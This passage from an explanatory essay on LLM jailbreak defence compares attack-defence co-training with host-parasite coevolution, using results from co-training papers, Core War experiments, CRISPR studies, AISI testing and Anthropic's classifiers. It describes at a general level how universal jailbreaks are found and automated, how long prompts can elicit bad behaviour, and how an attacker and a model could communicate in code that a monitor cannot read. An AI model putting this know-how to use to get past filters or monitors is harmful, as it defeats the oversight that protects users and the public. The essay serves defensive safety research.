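4. The system subtracts the other attacker's reward from each attacker's own, which gives −0.47 and +0.47. Training then makes the first attacker's rewrite less likely and the second's more likely.
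5. The attackers now stay fixed while two of the guards judge a stored prompt. Guards earn rewards for blocking harmful prompts and for letting harmless ones through, and training adjusts them in the same way.

The subtraction in step 4 matters because some requests are harder than others. A hard request lowers both attackers' rewards, so the difference between the rewards mostly reflects the quality of the rewrites.

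Other systems organise each training round differently. Wang and colleagues let the attacker practise for several attempts before they retrained the defender, and Liu and colleagues had a single model play both attacker and defender.

### Learning rules that never settle

Suppose attack P works only against defence H, and attack p only against defence h, as in the matching-alleles model. The attacker mixes P and p, and the defender mixes H and h. A standard way for each side to learn its mix is a rule called multiplicative weights. The learner gives every option a weight and chooses options in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by

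e^(*η* × payoff),

where the payoff is what that option would have earned and *η* sets how fast the learner adjusts.

Selection changes a population in the same way. In the two-type model, each generation multiplied the odds of a type by its fitness relative to its rival's. If e^(*η* × payoff) stands for fitness, the two calculations are identical. With very small steps, both become what biologists call the replicator equation,

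d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is its fitness, and *f̄* is the average fitness of the population. A type spreads when it does better than average, whether the "type" is a parasite or a way of writing prompts.

Results about these learning rules therefore also apply to Hamilton and Zuk's cycle. The best known concern zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (2018), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a broad family of rules in continuous time, including this one. They proved that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every option, then from almost any other starting point the two sides keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began and never settle into the equilibrium. In the same year, Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update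 in Zero-Sum Games* that the step-by-step version of this rule moves away from such an equilibrium when both sides update together, until some options have almost no weight. These two results correspond to the closed loops and widening spirals of the host-parasite equations.

Averaging the mix over a closed loop cancels out the cycling. Let *x* be the share of H in the defender's mix. In continuous time, the log odds of P change at the rate *η*(2*x* − 1). The odds return to their starting value at the end of the loop, so these changes add up to zero and *x* averages exactly one half. In zero-sum games generally, the average mix approaches equilibrium even when the current mix does not, although with fixed-size steps it may only get close.

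This is of limited help to developers, because they normally release the latest version of a model, not the average of all versions. To benefit from the average, developers would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each request.

A small change to the rule can make the current mix settle too. In the "optimistic" version, each side responds to a forecast of twice the latest payoff minus the one before it. Daskalakis and Panageas (2019), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converge when the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough. In the game with P, p, H and h, with an *η* of 0.2, small swings grow by 0.5% a round under the ordinary rule, or 37% over a cycle of 63 rounds, but shrink by 0.5% a round under the optimistic rule.

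Pulling both sides towards a fixed mix also damps the cycle, as mutation does in the biological model, though it can shift the point where they settle. Many co-training systems do something similar. Pahwa and colleagues, for example, penalise attackers and guards for moving too far from their starting model.

These proofs show that co-training could cycle, but not that any particular system does. They assume a fixed list of options with known payoffs, whereas an attacking model can invent new attacks and must estimate how well they work. Most co-training is also not exactly zero-sum. In the worked example, an off-topic attack gets no reward even if it gets past every guard.

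### Digital Red Queen

A learner that practises only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones, so an old strategy could work again. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practising against past opponents prevents this. It used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Warriors can overwrite each other's instructions, copy themselves, or scan the memory for opponents.

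The researchers ran 96 series, each starting with a different warrior written by a person. A language model wrote and altered programs until one did well against that warrior. The winner joined the list of opponents and stayed unchanged, and in the next round the model had to produce a warrior that could beat the whole list. The researchers varied how many past winners a new warrior had to face, from only the latest to as many as ten.

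After each round, they matched the winner against 317 human-written warriors it had not trained on. The share that it beat or tied rose over the rounds, however many past winners it had faced in training. In a separate experiment with only one round, the researchers evolved one warrior against each of 294 human designs. Although 96% of these designs lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting warriors, the average warrior beat or tied only 28% of the designs. Longer training produced generalists, one of which beat or tied about 85% of human designs.

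The independent runs also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their results against the 317 human warriors, though their code stayed as varied as before. The trend in behaviour was weak and showed up only across many runs. At the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed less and less within each run, but this is partly an effect of the setup, since each new opponent matters less as the list of opponents grows.

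To look for cycles, Kumar and colleagues counted trios of winners in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer such trios when warriors faced up to ten past winners than when they faced only one. These rock-paper-scissors trios make a cycle possible, but they don't show that an old strategy came back. Still, the drop suggests that facing more past winners pushes the contest away from fluctuating selection and towards an arms race, much as keeping old examples does in the Sangfor system.

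Unlike hosts and parasites, every warrior in the experiment both attacks and defends. Each round also adds only one winner, so the list cannot show whether several types would coexist in a population. Keeping a variety of warriors, including weaker ones, did help in the search for each winner. The search program kept the best warrior it had found for each combination of memory use and number of running processes, even if warriors with other combinations were stronger. When the researchers made it keep only the best warrior overall, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

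Other training methods use past opponents more selectively. In fictitious self-play, a learner trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour, which in theory approaches equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles save a growing set of strategies, compute an equilibrium mixture of them, and train each new strategy against that mixture.

### Did anyone look for cycles?

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of co-training on jailbreaks. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack-Defense Co-Evolution for LLM Safety Alignment*, ran four rounds of ACE-Safety, whose attacker searches through sequences of rewrites. *MAGIC* (2026) describes an attacker that learns to rewrite requests repeatedly while the defender learns to refuse them. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard for 20 rounds against an attacker whose stock of strategies grew from 50 to 200. All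 four papers and Pahwa and colleagues report a stronger defence, but they differ in what else they measured.

| Study | Main result | Cycling | Forgetting | Variety of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The trained attacker's success fell from 73% to 7% | Not in the main results | Retested six older attacks | Sorted successful attacks by category |
| *MAGIC* | The defence improved without becoming less helpful | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract | Observed new combinations of strategies |
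| Li and colleagues | Three published attacks fell from 65.1% to 8.8% on average | Not in the main results | Tested the effect of retraining on attacks that still worked | Not in the main results |
| Qi and colleagues | The guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts | Only indirectly | Matched saved attackers with saved guards | Counted strategies in the stock |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Attack success was 36.0% without a guard and 4.6% with one | Inconclusive, on a code task | Matched saved versions, on a code task | Measured on a code task |

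In Wang and colleagues' study, practice against the original defender raised the attacker's success rate from 55% to 73%, and retraining the defender cut it to 4%. The attacker then practised again and reached 9%, and more retraining brought it down to 7%. Nearly all of the fall happened in the first round. The rates come from 100 harmful requests with eight tries at each, so the last three differ by only a few requests.

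Pahwa and colleagues' figures compare training methods rather than change over time. A guard trained only on a fixed set of examples reduced attack success from 36.0% to 9.2%. Co-training one attacker with one guard brought it to 8.2%, and co-training four attackers with four guards brought it to 4.6%. Most of the reduction therefore came from having a guard, and most of the rest came from training several attackers and guards together.

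DARWIN estimates a similar benefit from adaptation. Its guard, trained against an attacker that used the guard's responses to develop new strategies, caught 95.0% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine test sets. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker caught 89.6%. One trained against an attacker that kept gathering strategies without using the guard's responses to guide its search caught 91.7%.

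Qi and colleagues came closest to repeating the pond experiment. They saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and tried every pairing. Later attackers did better against earlier guards, and later guards were better at resisting earlier attackers. For example, the attacker saved at 150 strategies beat the guard saved at 50 on 84% of requests. In a full cycle, at least some early attackers should have regained their success against later guards, so the reported pattern looks more like an arms race. The design encourages an arms race because the attacker keeps every effective strategy it has found.

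Pahwa and colleagues made a similar comparison on a different task, in which attackers hide a security flaw in a code change and defenders try to spot it. Against the first version of their opponents, attackers went from escaping detection 19% of the time to 37%, and defenders' accuracy rose from 62% to 89%. Against current opponents, attackers escaped about 14% of the time, with no trend over 1,000 rounds. Both sides kept changing while the success rate stayed level, as in weeks 5 to 8 of the invented series.

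They also considered counting the pairs of defenders in which each does better than the other against some attacker, which might have revealed a cycle. They decided against it because chance variation alone would make about 14 of the 15 pairs fit that description.

Wang and colleagues' results show the first half of a cycle, in which a common kind of attack declines because the defence responds to it. Fiction and role-play were the most successful kind of attack on the original defender. They made up about a quarter of successful strategies according to the text, although a figure caption calls them the majority. After the defender trained on the successful attacks, their share fell below 5%, and technical language and hypothetical questions became the leading kinds. Two rounds are too few to see whether fiction and role-play would recover, and the researchers deliberately made that unlikely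 by retraining from the original model each time to reduce forgetting. The average success rate of six older attacks fell from 15.0% to 0.2% and then to zero.

Training attackers and defenders together does not by itself keep their strategies varied. In Pahwa and colleagues' system, a tournament replaces the lowest-scoring attacker and guard every 50 rounds. Part of each one's score is how much it differs from the others on its side. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the reward for being different, the strategies covered 3.2 of six possible dimensions instead of 5.4, and training collapsed in five of 12 runs instead of one. The variety seems to have depended on a reward for being different, which Hamilton and Zuk's parasites do not need.

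Forgetting would be more likely if resistance made models much less useful, but the measured losses are mostly small. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Pahwa and colleagues' guard raised refusals from 2.1% to 3.8%. Li and colleagues' version of Llama 3 refused 20.4% of such requests, up from 19.8%. Wang and colleagues' defender kept its average score on 11 tests of general ability, though it got worse at following instructions and at arithmetic.

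Keeping the guard from blocking harmless requests takes effort. Nine in ten of the prompts that Qi and colleagues used in each training round were harmless, and half of those were disguised to look like jailbreaks. In one difficult test, their guard let through 80% of the harmless requests, compared with 59% when trained without the disguised prompts and 25% when trained with no harmless prompts.

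### How an outside attacker might fare

A defender trained against one attacker may learn to resist it without becoming much harder for others to break. In Wang and colleagues' first round, their own attacker's success rate fell from 73% to 4%, while that of a published adaptive method fell only from 100% to 96%. The published method's rate fell to 38% after the second round. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because they come from a judge that applies simple rules, and a language model acting as judge had counted most of the attacks on the original defender as failures. Even so, the defender's success against the trained attacker did not reliably predict its success against the published one.

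Qi and colleagues tried their attacker on defenders that other teams had released. It succeeded on 92% of requests against Wang and colleagues' defender, and on 97% to 100% against three versions of MAGIC's defender. Qi and colleagues' attacker had up to 60 tries per request, whereas Wang and colleagues' had eight, but the extra tries probably don't explain the whole difference. If every try had the same chance of success, an attacker that succeeded on 7% of requests within eight tries would succeed on about 42% within 60. The two studies also used different requests and judges, so the gap is not a precise measure of how much better the outside attacker was.

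Li and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence, because their 8.8% comes from three published attack methods that were not used in training. But those methods were not designed with this defence in mind, and Nasr and colleagues showed how much that can matter. When Li and colleagues used their own search with strategies left out of training, attacks succeeded 10.8% to 18.2% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 84.7% to 92.3% without the defence.

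DARWIN's guard also became better at stopping unfamiliar kinds of attack. Qi and colleagues kept several families of attack out of the training and used them to write test prompts. The share that got past the guard fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end, compared with 49% for a guard whose attacker never gained new strategies. The guard had clearly learned something that applied beyond the attacks in its training, but about a quarter of the test prompts still worked without being tailored to it.

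Training a defender against many attackers should help, since no single attacker's habits then dominate. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* proposes scoring every attacker against every defender, and judging defenders on both the attacks they stop and the harmless requests they refuse. With 100 attackers and 100 defenders, each generation takes 10,000 matches, and each match requires at least one call to a language model. The paper leaves open whether training would settle or become unstable with many more attackers and defenders.

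A larger population still contains only the attackers the developer thought to build. To estimate how the finished defence would perform in real use, the developer could freeze it and have people and newly trained attackers attack it, with a stated number of tries. The attackers should be new because a guard may be unusually good at blocking the ones it trained with, as Pahwa and colleagues' results suggest. Training raised their attackers' success rate against another team's guard from 12.4% to 27.8%, but their own guard, which had trained alongside those attackers, let through only 9.3% of the same prompts.

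## How the contest could settle

Unlike co-training, which ends when the developer stops it, the public contest has no set end point. The cycles in Hamilton and Zuk's model can continue indefinitely, but many real parasites stop cycling. Some die out, and others persist at a low level because infection has become difficult. Either could also happen to jailbreaks.

### Bacteria that drove a virus extinct

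Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR-Cas. A bacterium that survives an infection stores a short piece of the virus's DNA, known as a spacer, and uses it to recognise and destroy the same virus later. A single mutation in the virus can defeat a spacer, but the arms race can still end quickly. In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) infected *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that had a working CRISPR system, and the virus was extinct after five days. On bacteria without one, the virus survived in all six cultures until the experiment stopped at 30 days.

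The team suspected that the virus had died out because different bacteria had stored different spacers. To test this, they isolated 48 immune clones and grew them singly or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48, always alongside a competitor that resisted the virus in another way. With one clone, the virus remained abundant in 44 of 48 cultures. With all 48, it quickly died out every time. Within two days, the virus evolved to overcome 43 of the clones grown singly, but the team never detected a virus that had overcome any clone in the mixtures of 24 or 48.

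A simple calculation shows why mixing helps. Suppose each infected cell releases *B* new viruses, and each of these enters one cell at random and dies if that cell is immune. A virus that has overcome *m* of *n* equally common clones then leaves, on average,

*Bm*/*n*

descendants. Let *B* be 20, an invented figure. A virus that has overcome one clone leaves 20 descendants where that clone grows alone, 3.3 in a mixture of six, and 0.83 in a mixture of 24. In the last case its numbers shrink even though it has a useful mutation, and a shrinking population has fewer chances to acquire the next one.

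A mixture might also do well merely because it is more likely to include one unbeatable clone. To check this, van Houte and colleagues compared each mixture with its best member grown alone. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50%.

Diversity stopped helping when the researchers gave the virus an anti-CRISPR gene, which disables the immune system itself. This virus persisted no matter how many clones it faced, and *m* now equalled *n* in the formula.

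### Varied defences across copies and layers

All copies of a given chatbot run the same model behind the same filters, much like a culture of one clone. A developer could run different defences on different copies, but the benefit would be smaller than in the experiment. As in the game with ten defences, variety would mainly slow attackers down, because they can try a failed jailbreak again on another copy, whereas a virus is destroyed when it enters a cell that is immune to it.

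Variety would not stop broad attacks either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a few prompts worked reliably on every model. These are the closest parallel to a virus with an anti-CRISPR gene.

Variety between companies' models protects even less, because attackers, unlike the viruses in the experiment, can choose which one to try.

Layering different defences around a single model may be a better use of variety. Of the five clones that the virus never overcame, three carried more than one spacer against it, so a virus would have needed several mutations at once. Similarly, a jailbreak has to get past the input filter, the model's own refusals and the output filter. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the layers share, and each layer still misses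 10% in total, about 2.05% get through, some twenty times as many. Layers trained on the same examples may well share such weaknesses.

A strong outer layer can also hide the loss of an inner one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with and without its outer biological classifiers. Without the classifiers, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. With the full safeguards on, every variant refused the task. An attacker outside the company would not have noticed the weakness without getting past the classifiers, after which the model would have offered little resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark even without the classifiers.

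Even very good defence layers could not make a jailbreak extinct, because attackers can store jailbreaks they no longer use. At most, attackers would stop using jailbreaks, and whether they stop depends on what they stand to gain.

### When an attack costs more than it yields

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker *k*, succeeds with probability *s*, and leads to detection with probability *d*. A success is worth *V*, detection costs *L*, and either one ends the search. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as

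*sV* > *k* + *dL*.

Suppose an attempt costs $5, success is worth $10,000 to the attacker, detection loses the attacker $1,000, and one attempt in a thousand leads to detection. The expected cost of an attempt (the right-hand side) is then $6, so the attacker should continue if at least one attempt in about 1,700 succeeds. If better monitoring catches one attempt in 50, the expected cost rises to $25, and the attacker needs at least one success in 400.

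A developer can therefore discourage attacks without making them impossible, but some people will give up much sooner than others. At the original risk of detection, someone who values success at $100 gives up once fewer than 6% of attempts succeed. Someone who values it at $1 million continues until the success rate falls below one in 166,000. As a defence improves, the remaining attackers will tend to be the most determined and perhaps the most skilled. The share of attempts that succeed could then rise even as the number of successes falls.

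The best evidence on how much effort searching takes comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

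Those two systems do not establish a general trend, because biological misuse is among the best-defended areas and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) contrasts five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However long they took to find, these jailbreaks got answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

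AISI attributed the differences in models' resistance to attack mainly to how much effort companies had put into their safeguards. Models did not become more resistant simply by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. Attacks could therefore become easier again if a company put less effort into its safeguards.

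The cost of finding a jailbreak could also fall if attackers automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Building such a tool takes expertise, but its owner can reuse it, so the hours of expert work spent on each new model become a poor measure of cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* avoids this problem by estimating costs in dollars, though its figure of over $14,000 for the two strongest models assumes a random search rather than a clever one.

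### Anthropic's classifiers

One of the improvements that AISI credited was a set of filters from Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developer writes a "constitution" that defines which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable, and language models use it to generate large numbers of training examples. One classifier trained on these examples screens requests, and another checks the answer as the model produces it. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

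In this first design, the output classifier checked answers without the requests that led to them, and some answers look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a version that checks each answer in the context of the whole conversation. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. The full system used a fortieth of the computation needed to run the more demanding classifier on everything.

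Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this system with eight harmful questions. No attack got answers to all eight that were as detailed as those of an undefended model. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, this result would make a true rate above about one per 570 hours unlikely (below a 5% chance). But the best attackers may be much faster than the average tester, and an attack that got seven detailed answers would have counted as a failure.

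The system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, so at most one request in 2,000 was harmless and still refused. With so few harmless requests refused, Anthropic has little reason to remove the defence.

Safeguards against hacking seem to interfere with legitimate use more than safeguards against weapons research do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. AISI's findings suggest a reason for the difference between hacking and weapons research. A developer can block a kind of request more easily when few people have a harmless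 reason to make it, and ordinary programming resembles hacking more than ordinary conversation resembles weapons research.

A developer can make successful attacks less valuable as well as rarer. Fable 5's fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8 has this effect. Anthropic reported that, because of this fallback, the two models performed about equally well on cyber tasks, and it judged Fable 5's cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. For Fable 5.1, paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, so the attackers broke a safeguard but got their answer from a less capable model. In the inequality, *V* had fallen while *s* stayed above zero.

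### New jailbreaks at a low rate

Developers could also keep the success rate low while new jailbreaks continue to replace old ones. Microbes and their viruses often behave somewhat like this. *Diversified local CRISPR-Cas immunity to viruses of Sulfolobus islandicus* describes the most commonly reported dynamic in microbes as a series of sweeps, in which one resistant type after another takes over. Samples taken at different times differ greatly, though each contains little variety.

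For jailbreaks, the level depends on how fast attackers find new ones and how long each lasts. Multiplying the rate of discovery by the average lifetime gives *N*, the average number that work at any one time. If discoveries come at random, the chance that none works at a given moment is e^(−*N*). The figures below are invented.

| New jailbreaks a month | How long each works | Average number working | Chance that none works |
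| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 days | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 day | 0.07 | 94% |
| 20 | 1 day | 0.67 | 51% |

Faster patching moves the contest from the first row to the second, even though attackers still find jailbreaks at the same rate. If attackers then automate their search and find ten times as many, much of the improvement disappears.

This arrangement does not depend on old jailbreaks working again, and developers try to prevent that. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Known attacks also work less often on Anthropic's newer models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a company that buys jailbreaks from researchers. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended before 0DIN had finished testing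 it.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement on its own cyber jailbreak tests, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI used different attacks and tested the whole system, where outer filters can catch what the model fails to refuse.

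The improvement is not steady, however. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessors in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The change of attacking model may not be the only reason, because in Anthropic's own tests Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1, though isolated successes like Franco's would not necessarily count as one.

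The measured attack success rate also depends on who judges the answers. Franco asked five language models to review 6,840 apparent successes. Four models each rated between 58% and 67% of them harmful, and the fifth rated 20% harmful. A developer that changed judges between versions could easily report an improvement or a decline that had not happened.

Even a low success rate can produce many harmful answers. If people made a million attempts like Franco's on Fable 5, the 2.7% success rate would give about 27,000. That would be a serious failure for fraud or harassment, where harm grows with the number of answers, but the same rate might be low enough to stop most attackers from making a weapon that requires dozens of correct answers in a row.

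### Proofs that some attack remains

Two theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that attackers will eventually run out of holes to exploit, although each argument depends on its assumptions. Attackers would run out if the number of holes were limited and every patch closed one permanently.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Let the bad part have a small weight *α*. When the model reads a prompt, it in effect updates these weights according to which part would be more likely to produce such text. Suppose each suitable sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad part by e^*β*. After *n* sentences the odds are

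*α*/(1 − *α*) × e^(*nβ*),

and the two parts have equal weight when

*n* = ln((1 − *α*)/*α*)/*β*.

With *β* = 1, a prompt needs 14 sentences to bring out a bad part with a weight of one in a million, and 28 if the weight is one in a million million. Training that makes bad behaviour much rarer may therefore lengthen the necessary prompt only modestly. Wolf and colleagues conclude that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts can do so more reliably.

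The argument requires the bad part to have some weight, the two parts to remain distinguishable, and the model to accept a long enough prompt. Real models may not divide cleanly into two such parts. The theorem also does not cover filters around the model or provide a way to find the sentences an attacker would need.

A developer might also avoid the first condition by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model, since a jailbreak cannot extract what a model does not know. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving some harmful data out of training can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. In October 2026, it reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by a user. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge for itself.

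*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient prompt filter works for some language models. An attacker can easily construct harmful prompts for these models that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof relies on the model being able to do more computation than the filter, so it can understand a disguised request that the filter cannot. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

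AISI describes a practical version of this problem, in which an attacker and a model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that all models are like this. A developer could give the filter more computing power, which would slow answers, or have it block anything it cannot interpret, which would increase over-refusal. The proof also concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out defences that have this access, such as the linear probes in Anthropic's newer system.

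Neither proof shows that the remaining attacks are affordable. If one prompt in a million million worked and an attacker tried prompts at random for one cent each, finding it would cost about $10 billion on average. Real attackers search far more efficiently because a model's responses help them decide what to try next. Experiments like AISI's are needed to measure the difference, which changes with each model and each new attack method.

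### Attackers who go elsewhere

A parasite that can no longer infect its host may survive on another species, and an attacker can likewise switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that people refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, attract attention or find one that helps. If so, how much a strong defence protects society depends on the weakest comparable model within reach.

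The inequality changes accordingly. If another model already offers help worth *W*, a jailbreak of the stronger model adds only *V* − *W*, and the attacker should keep trying only while

*s*(*V* − *W*) > *k* + *dL*.

In the first set of numbers, one attempt in 100 succeeds. With *W* at $9,500, each attempt on the stronger model has an expected gain of $5 and an expected cost of $6, so the attacker leaves that model alone. Its developer would see attacks decline and might credit the defence, although the attacker now gets 95% of the value elsewhere.

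Differences in access can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's latest pair of models is again a single model with two sets of safeguards, and that those on Mythos 5.2 are looser, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who could misuse an approved organisation's access to Mythos would have less need to jailbreak Fable.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to close off. Davies found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and their developers cannot patch the copies people have downloaded. Open-weight models are usually less capable, but the gap has been shrinking. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. During most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

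AISI therefore sees safeguards on the most capable systems as a way to gain time. It calls the period between defenders learning that a capability exists and malicious users being able to use it in practice the "adaptation buffer". With a gap of six months, even a perfect defence on a model released in January would keep its cyber abilities from most attackers only until about July. Software companies could use those months to find and fix the vulnerabilities the model can already detect.
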